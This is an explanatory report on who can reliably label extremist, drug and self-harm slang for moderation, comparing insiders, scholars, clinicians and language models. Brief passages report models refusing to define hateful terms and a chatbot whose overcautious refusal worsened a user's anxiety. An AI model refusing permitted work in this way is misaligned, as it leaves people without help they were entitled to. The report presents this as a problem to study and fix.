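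The same study gives a good reason to involve these organisations. Adding precise definitions to the instructions for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, helped most with rhetoric, such as classical antisemitic tropes. People who know the history of a trope can write such a definition once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of reports.

Some projects recruit people who are close to targeted groups without requiring them to belong to one. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) employed 13 independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Their work brings them into contact with both the people who spread extreme speech and the people it targets, which gives them a wide view. But they are proxy experts, although the title could suggest that the affected communities did the labelling.

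An annotator can also be professionally trained and belong to a targeted group. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) used two research engineers to label radical content, including alt-right posts. One was a practising Muslim of North African background, and so belonged to a group that the alt-right attacks. Such skilled labour is expensive. The annotation took 12 person-months and cost €72,000, excluding supervision and overheads.

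### Scholars

Scholars learn the slang by reading posts, so their knowledge stays current only while they keep reading. De Kock and colleagues used scholars to produce two of the largest expert-checked lists of extremist vocabulary, one for each forum.

A program first chose the words for the annotators to check. It placed users and words in the same mathematical space, based on who used which words and when, and selected the words closest to the centres of each forum's user groups. This gave 3,050 candidates per forum. The annotators were doctoral researchers in sociology who specialised in the groups' online rhetoric, and they earned $37 an hour. They saw each word with ten posts that used it.

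To judge a word, annotators considered whether seeing someone use it in a neutral place such as Twitter would make them more inclined to think that the person belonged to the group. A yes counted strongly in favour of the word but was not essential. Annotators could also accept names of people important to the group, words borrowed from elsewhere and words that had since spread to the general public. They were told to include borderline words.

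The question is about membership, so a word can count without being harmful or even having a hidden meaning. "Incel" counts, for example, though most newspaper readers now know what it means.

Before the main task, one of the paper's authors and the annotators labelled a pilot sample of 50 words for each forum. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other. If about half the words in a sample were in-group language, a kappa of 0.76 would mean roughly six disagreements. This is good agreement for a subjective question, but both sides were academics who had learned the slang as outsiders, so they could have shared misunderstandings.

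One annotator then labelled each full list alone, confirming 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. The incel total is large partly because incels build many words from the same parts. Of the 1,401 words, 570 contain one of seven common parts, such as "cel", which turns "tall" into "tallcel", a tall incel. Anyone who learns the seven parts can recognise a large share of the vocabulary without further help from an expert.

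The lists also probably miss much of the newest slang, because the program ignored words that 20 or fewer people had used and worked from yearly snapshots, which the researchers chose because they wanted stable vocabulary. The program also excluded non-alphabetic characters, so it missed codes such as the triple parentheses that antisemites put around names. Since Stormfront users rely heavily on symbols, the count of 399 may understate how much coded language they use.

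De Kock and colleagues warn that their annotators may know recent slang better than older slang, and could therefore misread posts from 2018. Scholars can also misread newer posts if their knowledge is out of date. GNET (2021) recommends regular training in current extremist language for non-specialist moderators and data labellers.

Scholars' knowledge has geographical limits too. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for extremist texts in Dolma, a public collection of documents for training language models. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the AI-flagged texts three times, on different days. She could not classify four of them, which seemed to be about local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world. A local fact-checker might have recognised the people and events.

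Scholars also have political views, which can affect the labeling guide. Political scientists oversaw the guide for *FASCIST-O-METER*, which crowd workers used to label 1,000 forum posts. The paper treats Donald Trump's politics as an example of neo-fascism and calls for active opposition to the movement. Someone who rejects that description would have reason to distrust the labels, even if the crowd workers followed the guide carefully.

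When a codebook is clear, trained outsiders can replace scholars for much of the routine work. In *Leader-driven or Leaderless*, Nefriana, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained three native English speakers to recognise eight extremist ways of framing a story, such as presenting the in-group as victims. Each week, the annotators labelled about 100 texts and met to discuss problems. Their pairwise kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, which overlaps with the sociologists' scores. However, victimhood is easier to describe in a codebook than a hidden meaning.

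### Can language models decode extremist slang?

De Kock and colleagues also tested seven language models on the sociologists' task, using the same candidate words. The best was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. As a baseline, the table includes the F1 score of a program that labels every candidate as in-group language.

| | Incels | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate words | 3,050 | 3,050 |
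| Words the experts confirmed | 1,401 | 399 |
| Best model's F1 (out of 100) | 80.0 | 64.4 |
| F1 from accepting every word | 63 | 23 |
| Correct definitions with ten example posts (%) | 90.3 | 73.5 |

Nearly half of the incel candidates were genuine slang, so even indiscriminate guessing scores well on them, which helps explain why the model seems much better on incel slang. Compared with that baseline, the model gained 17 points on Incels and 41 on Stormfront. Without the 570 words built from common parts, the best incel score fell to 71.0. Giving models the full instructions given to the human experts, rather than a bare definition of in-group language, raised the best scores by about 10 points, so some of the difficulty lay in understanding the task.

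A moderator usually needs to know what a word means as well as whether it belongs to a group. The researchers had Llama 3.3 write definitions, and the human experts judged them. For incel terms, 44.7 per cent of the definitions were correct when the model received only the word and a general description of in-group language, and 90.3 per cent when it received the forum's name, fuller instructions and ten posts using the word. The model evidently inferred many meanings from how the words were used.

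Context helped less on Stormfront because many of its codes are acronyms or symbols. "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", a Ku Klux Klan slogan. Llama 3.3 wrongly expanded it to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which fits the sentence. Even many similar posts might not reveal the right meaning, but a former Klan member or a good glossary could supply it.

Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the model received were about real helicopters. A person who already knew the meme would not have depended on those posts.

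Llama 3.3 is now old, and no published test appears to cover today's leading models on extremist slang. They would probably do better, but results on related tasks suggest the improvement will be uneven. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded Chinese reviews and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught most of the coded expressions but raised more false alarms. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited moderation systems on reclaimed slurs and found that none reliably matched the community's judgement. Adding explicit definitions changed the systems' justifications more than their decisions.

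The 30 texts that Mattheis read suggest a similar problem with extremist writing. Google's Gemma 4 had flagged all of them and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini had confirmed them as extremist, but Mattheis classed only ten that way. Six were hate speech without a recognisable extremist narrative, and four were news reports. Part of the gap arises because the models used three broad definitions of extremism, while Mattheis looked for known narratives, conspiracy theories or promotion of extremist figures. But a news report about terrorists is not extremist under any sensible definition, and a platform would be wrong to remove it.

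Giving a model a glossary can improve its detection of coded language, but can also make it worse. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles for testing models. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) used an English slang glossary of about 22,000 entries from Wiktionary, including its incel terms. A program looked up words from each post and added any relevant definitions to the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and outdated model. The share of misogynistic English posts that the model caught fell from 96.6 to 80.6 per cent. With a smaller Italian glossary, the share of misogynistic Italian comments it caught rose from 89.1 to 91.6 per cent. Every message in both tests was misogynistic, so the study cannot show whether the glossaries reduced false alarms.

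Explaining how people disguise meaning may work better than listing disguised words. Firoozfar and colleagues also tested their classification of disguise methods on 800 Chinese reviews without adapting it, and it produced higher F1 scores than the alternatives in all three models. Such a classification does not go out of date whenever a community replaces a word, but it cannot show what a particular acronym means.

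Models sometimes refuse to discuss the material. Llama 3.3 occasionally declined to define a hateful term, mostly when the instructions did not mention the research purpose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), a small Llama model refused more often than any other model tested, but instructions that guided its reasoning step by step cut refusals almost to zero. Developers can therefore fix much of this problem by changing the instructions, without hiring anyone.

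*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, argues that automated systems are ill-equipped to detect implicit extremist content and that trained human moderators are indispensable. Its example is an AI-generated Dutch song against asylum centres, which alludes to the "great replacement" conspiracy theory without plainly breaking Spotify's rules. The article does not test any current model, and its claim is too sweeping if an older model could correctly define 90 per cent of incel terms from ten posts. Its practical advice is sounder. It recommends that AI screen posts first and that trained people then review them, with more than one person checking each decision.

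For slang, that review could start with definitions that a model drafts from recent posts. Scholars could check the drafts and send former extremists only the terms that the posts do not explain. A former extremist who knew what "KLASP" stood for could explain it in seconds, without reading thousands of posts.

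## Who can label drug and self-harm slang?

People who use drug and self-harm slang usually aren't attacking anyone, and they are often the ones most at risk. Removing a racist post protects the people it insults, but removing a post by someone going through withdrawal may cut that person off from advice. Projects also have no separate group of target insiders to recruit, so they have to choose between speaker insiders and proxy experts such as clinicians, pharmacists and police.

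The same street name for a drug can also appear in an advertisement, a boast, a warning about a bad batch, a recovery diary or a request for help. Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction*, collected TikTok videos through drug-related hashtags and sorted 351 of them by topic. About 34 per cent advocated recovery and 28 per cent were satirical, while only 26 per cent showed a drug. TikTok may already have removed the worst videos, so these figures describe what users can easily find. Even so, a filter that blocked the hashtags would have removed more recovery videos than any other kind.

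Many people who post about drugs on Reddit are asking questions. *Decoding the Narratives* (2024), which includes 500 hand-labelled posts about drug experiences, found that these questions were often about a drug's effects or how to take it. The person asking could be about to try a drug for the first time or trying to avoid an overdose.

### Two ambiguous examples

"Fenty" can mean fentanyl, a powerful opioid, or a make-up brand. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found 492 tweets containing the word in a 1 per cent sample of Twitter from September 2022. One of the researchers judged that only 33 or 37 of them were about opioids (the paper's text and tables differ). Most people could tell a tweet about lipstick from one about an overdose. But a tweet can be about fentanyl because the person who wrote it is selling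 the drug, using it or mourning someone who died from it, and the study did not label these differences.

A message about eating disorders can be dangerous without containing any slang. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, quote the researcher Savannah Erwin, who imagines someone asking a chatbot what behaviours to look out for in a teenager. A worried parent might ask this, but so might a teenager who wants to know what to hide. An annotator who knew all the slang would still have to guess which of them was asking.

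### How software learns drug slang

The simplest way to find drug posts is to search for words on a list. For a 2019 study of opioid tweets, *Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing for Geolocation-Centric Monitoring and Characterization*, a team led by a medical toxicologist chose unambiguous street names from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) website. Leaving out ambiguous names reduces false alarms but misses many posts, and keeping them can be worse. When Carpenter and colleagues tried a full DEA list on a set of tweets, about 19 in 20 of the tweets it flagged had nothing to do with opioids. The list also lacked the words "fentanyl" and "opioid".

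Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, looked instead for words that fit where drug names fit. They started with 33 formal drug names and 1.27 million Reddit posts. Their software found the sentences containing those names and hid the name in each. A language model then guessed the missing word. If none of its five best guesses was a known drug name, the software discarded the sentence as too vague, since "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about heroin or about jobs. For each remaining sentence, the model estimated how likely every word in its vocabulary was to fill the gap, and the software added up the results:

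score of a word = sum, over all remaining sentences, of the probability that the word fills the gap

The highest-scoring words were the candidates for slang. Five of the top 10, and 36 of the top 100, were on a DEA list that Zhu and colleagues used as the answer key. The DEA wrote the list for police, and the researchers acknowledge that it is incomplete. They examined ten of the software's apparent errors and decided that only five were wrong. One of the other five was "mushrooms", which the list omitted.

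The method produced many false matches in a preliminary test on racial slurs. The researchers suspect this is because drug slang has specific meanings, while people in the test collection used slurs loosely. They also doubt that everyone who uses drug slang is hiding something. On a drug forum, someone who always wrote "marijuana" instead of "pot" might look like an undercover police officer.

Even a complete list could not settle whether "speed" means amphetamines or quickness in a particular post. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, therefore built JEDIS, a program that classifies each word using the sentence it appears in. It needs no human labels for training. It uses each appearance of 46 unambiguous drug names in forum posts as a positive example, and other nouns as negative examples, some from the same sentences and some from sentences without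 a known drug name. It hides the chosen word so that the model must learn the contexts in which drug names appear instead of memorising the 46 names.

Hiding the word has a cost, because "Oh boy do I love ___" suits both ketamine and Fridays. A second model therefore examines the word itself, and JEDIS combines the two estimates:

p = α × p(context) + (1 − α) × p(word)

Here p, the probability that the word is drug slang, is a weighted average of an estimate from the context, with weight α, and an estimate from the word itself. Training sets α between 0.90 and 0.99, so the word itself matters only in close cases. For example, if α is 0.95, a context estimate of 0.52 and a word estimate of 0.10 give a p of 0.499, just under an even chance.

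To test JEDIS, the researchers recruited two annotators from a cybersecurity company that monitors malicious activity online. They labelled 1,000 sentences from Reddit drug forums and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a drug market that the FBI shut down in 2013. None of the sentences contained the 46 names. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on one set and 0.87 on the other, but they worked for the same company and used the same guidelines.

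JEDIS achieved F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.63 on the two sets, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for the best word-list method. GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 0.56 and 0.52. It caught about 79 per cent of the slang, but more than half of the words it flagged were not slang.

Some of the remaining errors come from how the labeling question was framed. The guidelines counted the name of a legal drug as slang if the writer was discussing abuse. With a prescription medicine, it is often unclear from the sentence whether the writer has a prescription. Song and colleagues suggest that whether to allow such posts may be a policy decision, which knowledge of slang can't settle.

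Newly invented terms are much harder to find. In *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated them by withholding 22 terms on the DEA list from the software during training. They mixed 440 sentences containing these terms into a much larger collection of posts. Four of the six older detectors they tried found none of the terms. The researchers' own method had a recall of 0.53 at its most permissive setting, but fewer than 1 in 200 of its flags were correct.

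### Large language models and the limits of the answer key

Large language models do much better. Carpenter and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on "fenty" and on "smack", which can mean heroin or hitting something. The table compares their results with those of the earlier methods, but it is not a ranking because the tasks differ.

| | Who supplied the correct answers | Result |
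|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | DEA list | 50% of the top 10 candidates correct |
| Li and colleagues | DEA list, with sentences checked by hand | Under 0.5% of flags correct |
| Song and colleagues | Two annotators from a cybersecurity company | F1 of 0.64 and 0.63 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, "fenty" | One of the researchers | F1 of 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Carpenter and colleagues, "smack" | One of the researchers | F1 of 0.54 to 0.86 |

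The models could also detect some drug references made with words they had never seen used for drugs. The researchers took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others, and replaced the slang with names of Pokémon characters. On average, the models caught 59 per cent of the opioid tweets, and 98 per cent of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. They missed the rest mainly because a short tweet may contain few other clues when its key word is unfamiliar.

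The labels are now a bigger problem than the models. A second author labelled 2,000 of the tweets, and the two researchers' kappa was only 0.56. The first labeller was often unsure herself. She marked 37 "fenty" tweets as opioid-related and 40 as unsure, compared with 28 and 102 for "smack", and 236 and 516 for "lean", which can mean a drink containing codeine. The main scores count "unsure" as "not about opioids", so a model that classified one of these tweets correctly could be marked wrong. All five of GPT-5's false alarms on "smack" were tweets the first labeller had been unsure about.

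She also probably made at least one mistake, marking a tweet as unrelated to opioids although it named a company that used to make codeine cough syrup. All four models flagged the tweet, and the researchers concluded that the models were probably right. Someone who had used the syrup might well have recognised the name.

The study probably overstates how much GPT-4 found. There were too many "lean" tweets to label them all, so the researcher labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged but only about 1 in 45 of those it had ruled out. On the labelled tweets, GPT-4's recall was 84 per cent. But 7 of the roughly 1,300 ruled-out tweets in the sample were about opioids, which suggests there were about 300 among the 58,000 ruled-out tweets. GPT-4 correctly flagged only 199. Its true recall on "lean" may therefore have been below 40 per cent, although an estimate based on seven tweets is very uncertain.

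### What could people who use drugs add?

None of these four projects reports employing people who use drugs to write or check its labels. Other projects have also relied on professionals to stand in for them. *Large-Scale Deep Learning–Enabled Infodemiological Analysis of Substance Use Patterns on Social Media* (2025) had specialists in mental health, substance use and public health label posts. *The Adverse Effects and Nonmedical Use of Methylphenidate* (2023) referred disagreements about posts on a stimulant medicine to clinical pharmacists. A pharmacist can judge whether a described effect is plausible but may not know what sellers call the drug.

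People who use drugs take part in other kinds of research. *Participant, peer and PEEP* (Greer, Amlani and colleagues, 2018) describes a project across British Columbia, Canada, whose research team included people who used or had used illicit drugs. Many drug services also employ peer workers, who draw on their own experience of drugs to support others. For *A Collaborative Approach to Understanding the Intersections of Practice and Policy*, Piatkowski and Kill (2024) interviewed 18 peers and involved peer researchers in planning, design and analysis.

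Such roles are less common in monitoring drug harms, the work closest to slang detection. *A rapid review of current engagement strategies with people who use drugs* (2023) found 11 articles in which people who use drugs were study participants, six in which they were consultants and three in which they were advisers. Published examples of researchers paying them to label slang are hard to find, so the case for doing so rests on inference.

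Community insiders would probably add most where other annotators are unsure. A peer worker might recognise that a list of prices is an advertisement, or that an odd-looking message is a warning about a local batch. Carpenter and colleagues' study of three words left about 660 tweets labelled "unsure", few enough for a small group of peer workers to review. If the peer workers could explain most of them, the project would have a better answer key. If they were unsure too, the tweets probably didn't contain enough information for anyone to label them.

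As with gang and extremist slang, one person's knowledge of drug or self-harm slang would be partial and could go out of date. Some peer workers may not want to help a platform find posts if the platform might then delete the warnings that keep their friends alive.

### Clinicians and people with lived experience

Research on eating disorders and mental health has consulted both clinicians and people with lived experience, but mostly about the risks of AI. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 experts on eating disorders for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most were clinicians or academic researchers, and the others included a dietitian, an activist and two people who had worked as analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online networks. Winecoff and Klyman first recruited people they knew, then asked them for further contacts, so the group may have been more like-minded than a random sample of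 experts.

From the interviews they identified seven risks. An AI system might:

- give general diet and health advice to someone for whom it is unsafe
- encourage disordered behaviour
- help a user hide symptoms
- produce "thinspiration", meaning images or text that glorify extreme thinness
- reinforce a user's negative beliefs about themselves
- draw too much attention to the body
- repeat stereotypes about who has eating disorders.

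The first risk is the hardest for an ordinary annotator to notice. One psychologist explained that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Advice to avoid doughnuts would look harmless to most people, and an early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, explicitly excluded dieting advice from its eating disorder category. The experts disagreed, however, about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

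Clinicians also lose some of their advantage when they have only text. In person, they use a patient's tone, history and body language to work out why the patient is asking a question, but a post may contain none of these. Clinicians mostly see people who reach treatment, and one of the experts noted that people from underserved groups are much less likely to be diagnosed or treated, so their language may be unfamiliar to clinicians.

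An analyst who reads the communities every day may be more useful than a clinician for labelling current codes. Winecoff and Klyman cite research which found that after Instagram restricted searches for certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users altered the spellings, and the variants became more complex over time. Automated removal has also caught posts by people in recovery, some of whom said they had lost a sense of community. An annotator therefore needs to recognise altered spellings and distinguish posts that encourage eating disorders from posts about recovery.

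People with lived experience can describe harms that professionals might overlook. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people who identified as having lived experience in mental health and had been psychologically harmed by using an AI chatbot. From 290 incidents, the researchers identified 19 kinds of AI behaviour, 21 kinds of harm and 15 kinds of context. Seven members of an advisory board on technology and mental health then reviewed these categories and suggested safer designs in three one-hour workshops.

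The survey included only people who had already had a bad experience, so it cannot show how common such experiences are. It does show that an overly cautious AI system can cause distress. One participant asked a chatbot for ways to reduce anxiety, and its refusal made the anxiety worse. None of the seven risks in the eating disorder study involves refusals, although one of its experts warned that removing all content about eating disorders would also remove material that reduces harm. The survey covered mental health in general and asked different questions, so the contrast may not be due to lived experience alone.

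The two groups also overlap. Winecoff and Klyman chose professionals over people with lived experience, but one of their advocates described going undiagnosed for 19 years and nearly dying. Researchers who want both kinds of knowledge may sometimes find them in the same person.

Neither study shows who should label slang, because both elicited risks and neither asked anyone to label a post or explain a coded term. Someone who can describe how a chatbot hurt them may not know the words that teenagers now use for self-harm, and a psychiatrist may not know them either. Having both groups interpret the same posts would test this, as it would for former extremists and scholars. Published tests of this kind are hard to find for self-harm slang.

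### Legal exposure and privacy

Recruiting speaker insiders creates risks that recruiting clinicians does not. Applicants' answers to questions about drug use could become a record of illegal activity, and so could an annotator's notes if the annotator writes that they know a word from buying the drug. Whether the police or a court could demand these records depends on the country and the project, so researchers should take legal advice before recruiting and should not promise more confidentiality than they can provide.

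Disclosing drug use can do damage even without legal consequences. Kim (2025), in *The engagement of people with lived experiences in substance use research*, reports that researchers who have used drugs face stigma, and that colleagues may doubt their trustworthiness because of their association with drug use. Many of Winecoff and Klyman's experts said that acknowledgement would encourage them to take part in further research, and the paper names nearly all of them. But a person who uses drugs may have good reason to refuse such credit, since it could expose them to this stigma.

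Paying people can also identify them. Chandra and colleagues paid most of their participants but not those they recruited through social media, because paying them would have meant collecting personal information. This followed their ethics board's advice and protected privacy, but it meant that some people described painful experiences without pay. Unpaid work would be hard to justify for annotation, which can take weeks. A project could have a trusted drug service or charity handle the payments, so that the developer never learns the annotators' names. The project could also ask annotators what a word means without asking how they know.

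The people who wrote the posts need protection as well. Song and colleagues removed usernames and email addresses from their data, and planned to share the labelled sentences only with researchers who stated a clear purpose and proved their identity. Carpenter and colleagues support monitoring drug trends across a population but strongly oppose using AI to censor, profile or criminalise individuals. They add that no one can reliably tell from posts whether a person uses opioids, since posts may be false. Annotators should know before they start whether their labels will support a health service, a platform's filter or the police, because their answers could expose people they know.

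### Should projects recruit people in recovery?

Winecoff and Klyman avoided recruiting people for their lived experience partly because discussing harmful AI interactions might trigger symptoms. This was a reasonable choice for a first study, especially since professionals could identify many of the risks. But they acknowledge that it limited what they could learn about everyday use and recommend involving people with lived experience in future work, with safeguards.

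Excluding everyone in recovery would be too cautious. Some already support other people for a living, and they may be better judges than a researcher of what they can handle. But labelling is riskier than a single interview, because an annotator may have to read hundreds of posts that encourage the behaviour they are trying to stop. A gentler approach could follow the workshops run by Chandra and colleagues, where participants discussed scenarios about a fictional user called Alex and so could contribute without describing their own worst moments.

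A labelling project could do something similar by sending people in recovery short, edited descriptions of unfamiliar terms instead of raw posts and pictures. Models and professionals could handle the rest. Annotators should be free to skip any item without giving a reason or losing pay, and the project would still need to monitor them for distress. People in an acute crisis should not do this work.

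## Which way do insiders' labels lean?

A group of annotators leans strict if it marks more posts as harmful than other groups do, and lenient if it marks fewer. Insiders could plausibly lean either way. A target insider may recognise an insult that others overlook, and has more to lose if it stays online. A speaker insider may know that a violent-sounding phrase is a joke, or may sympathise with the person who wrote it. The Chicago experts leaned both ways, marking more tweets as aggressive than the students did but fewer pictures of joints as substance use.

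Bhandari describes a cyberbullying study in which insiders were stricter than outsiders. People categorised their own posts, and outsiders who labelled the same posts were less likely to notice implicit references to bullying. Results are more mixed in studies with more annotators.

### Google's three pools of raters

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. An outside company recruited the raters using a 50-question screening test. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test so it would not teach raters the "right" answer to the cases under study.

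All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, which produced 382,500 ratings. The main question was whether a comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The scale ran from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic).

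The African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4 per cent of comments. For the LGBTQ pool the figure was 12.5 per cent. The differences went in both directions, and in these clashes the control pool was somewhat more often the stricter one. It rated 7.2 per cent of comments as toxic on average, compared with 4.5 per cent for the African American pool. In clashes with the LGBTQ pool, the figures were 6.6 and 5.3 per cent. (These appear to be percentages of all 25,500 comments, because when two averages on this scale differ by a point, at least one of them must be zero or lower.)

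Some disagreements fit the idea that insiders see attacks others miss. One commenter said a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Other disagreements fit the idea that insiders recognise harmless speech. Four of the five control raters objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but no LGBTQ rater did. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so they are not typical.

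Of the comments on which the pools clashed, 71 per cent mentioned one of the two groups, compared with about 49 per cent of those on which the pools' averages were identical. The researchers therefore recommend using specialised pools for comments that mention identities. But 71 per cent is not much higher than the share in the whole sample, which was about 67 per cent. If the same definition of a mention applies throughout, the African American and control pools clashed on about 13 per cent of comments that mentioned a group and 11 per cent of those that did not.

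Some clashes must also be due to chance, because two panels of five people from the same pool would sometimes differ by a point. On comments where individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, this would happen more than a tenth of the time. Goyal and colleagues compared the pools only with each other, so it is unclear how much of the 12 per cent is related to identity.

### Why a significant effect can be small

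To measure the overall lean, the researchers calculated odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In the table below, a number under 1 means the control pool was less likely than the insiders to apply the label.

| | Control against African American pool | Control against LGBTQ pool |
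|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Suppose LGBTQ raters called 20 per cent of comments toxic. Their odds would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.957 gives the control pool odds of about 0.239, or a probability of 19.3 per cent. The two pools would differ by only 7 comments in every 1,000.

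Each pool supplied 127,500 ratings, so even a difference this small can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The real uncertainty is probably greater than calculated, because the study had only hundreds of raters and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

The largest effects were for threats, which both groups of insiders reported more often than the control pool did. If African American raters saw a threat in 2 per cent of comments, an odds ratio of 0.714 would mean the control pool saw one in about 1.4 per cent. The insiders' higher rates fit the expectation that people who might be attacked are more alert to threats, though nobody checked whether the comments were threatening. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult, so a group can be stricter on one question and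 more lenient on another.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detection, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best and the one trained on African American raters' labels did worst. On a test set of news comments, the order was reversed. Specialised pools had not labelled either test set, so the scores cannot show whose labels were more accurate. The LGBTQ raters' classifier was better than the control classifier at not flagging harmless comments containing "queer", while the African American raters' classifier was worse, so knowing one community's language apparently did not help with another's.

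The study has limited relevance to coded language. Its raters were members of the two targeted groups, and its comments came from public arguments about those groups, which contain less private idiom than conversations within the groups. Goyal and colleagues recommend that future studies use more material from the communities themselves.

### Activists against amateurs

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) found that feminist and anti-racism activists identified less hate speech than amateurs from a crowdsourcing site did. Both groups labelled the same 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The activists were proxy experts, chosen for their knowledge of hate speech, though some may also have belonged to targeted groups.

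| | Racism (%) | Sexism (%) | Both (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 84.2 |
| Amateurs, majority vote | 5.8 | 19.0 | 1.5 | 71.9 |
| Amateurs, unanimous tweets only | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.1 | 85.2 |

By majority vote, the amateurs flagged about 26 per cent of the tweets, while the activists flagged about 15 per cent. The activists' labels agreed poorly with the amateurs' majority vote (a kappa of 0.34) but fairly well with their unanimous labels (0.70). Waseem suggests that experts could save time by focusing on the tweets amateurs disagree on. This would catch false alarms of the kind he found, but it would miss any coded language that every amateur overlooked.

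Activists could skip a tweet if they were unsure. Amateurs saw only the tweets that activists had labeled and had to label all of them, so some of their extra flags may have been guesses.

Waseem also reports that classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better than those trained on the amateurs', with an F1 score of 91.2 out of 100 compared with 86.4. But he tested each classifier against labels from the same group that had labelled its training data, and the activists' labels were easier to predict because so many were "neither". A simple baseline scored 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the amateurs', so the classifier trained on the amateurs' labels improved slightly more on its baseline. These scores are therefore not evidence that the activists were right about the disputed tweets, though they may well have been.

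### Racial bias in the activists' labels

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, including the activists'. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language an earlier model had associated with either Black or White Americans. They call these tweets "Black-aligned" and "White-aligned" because they did not know the writers' race.

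| Who labelled the training data | Tweets labelled | Label tested | Black-aligned tweets flagged (%) | White-aligned tweets flagged (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Researchers | 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Researchers | 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers | 24,783 | Hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Crowd workers | 91,951 | Hate speech | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

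The classifier trained on the activists' labels classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as White-aligned ones. This ratio is in the middle of the range across classifiers, so the activists' expertise does not seem to have prevented a disparity that also appeared with researchers' and crowd workers' labels. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may be prone to similar biases.

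This is compatible with Waseem's result, because annotators can flag few tweets in total and still flag too many by one group of speakers. An activist who knows a lot about sexism may know little about African American English, and could mistake a friendly use of a rude word for abuse.

The evidence against the activists is indirect, however, because Davidson and colleagues tested a classifier, not the people who had labelled its training data. Nobody knew how many tweets in each set were actually sexist. When the researchers looked only at tweets containing a common sexist insult, the ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.2, which suggests that much of the gap came from how often people used certain words. The choice of training tweets could also have caused part of the gap, since Waseem drew his sample from tweets that matched a short list of search terms. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An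 Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, note that a single user had written 44 per cent of the sexist tweets in an earlier dataset from the same source, and a classifier trained on such data may partly learn how one person writes.

The amateurs' labels for the same 6,909 tweets would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could train one classifier on the activists' labels and another on the amateurs', then compare the ratios. Because the tweets would be identical, any difference would have to come from the labels.

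### Do demographics predict how someone will label?

If identity strongly determined annotators' judgements, a project could predict their lean from a recruitment form. Some studies find that attitudes linked to identity affect how people label. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), conservative annotators and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that the political views, personality and sexist attitudes of 109 crowd workers affected how much they tagged as misogynistic hate speech.

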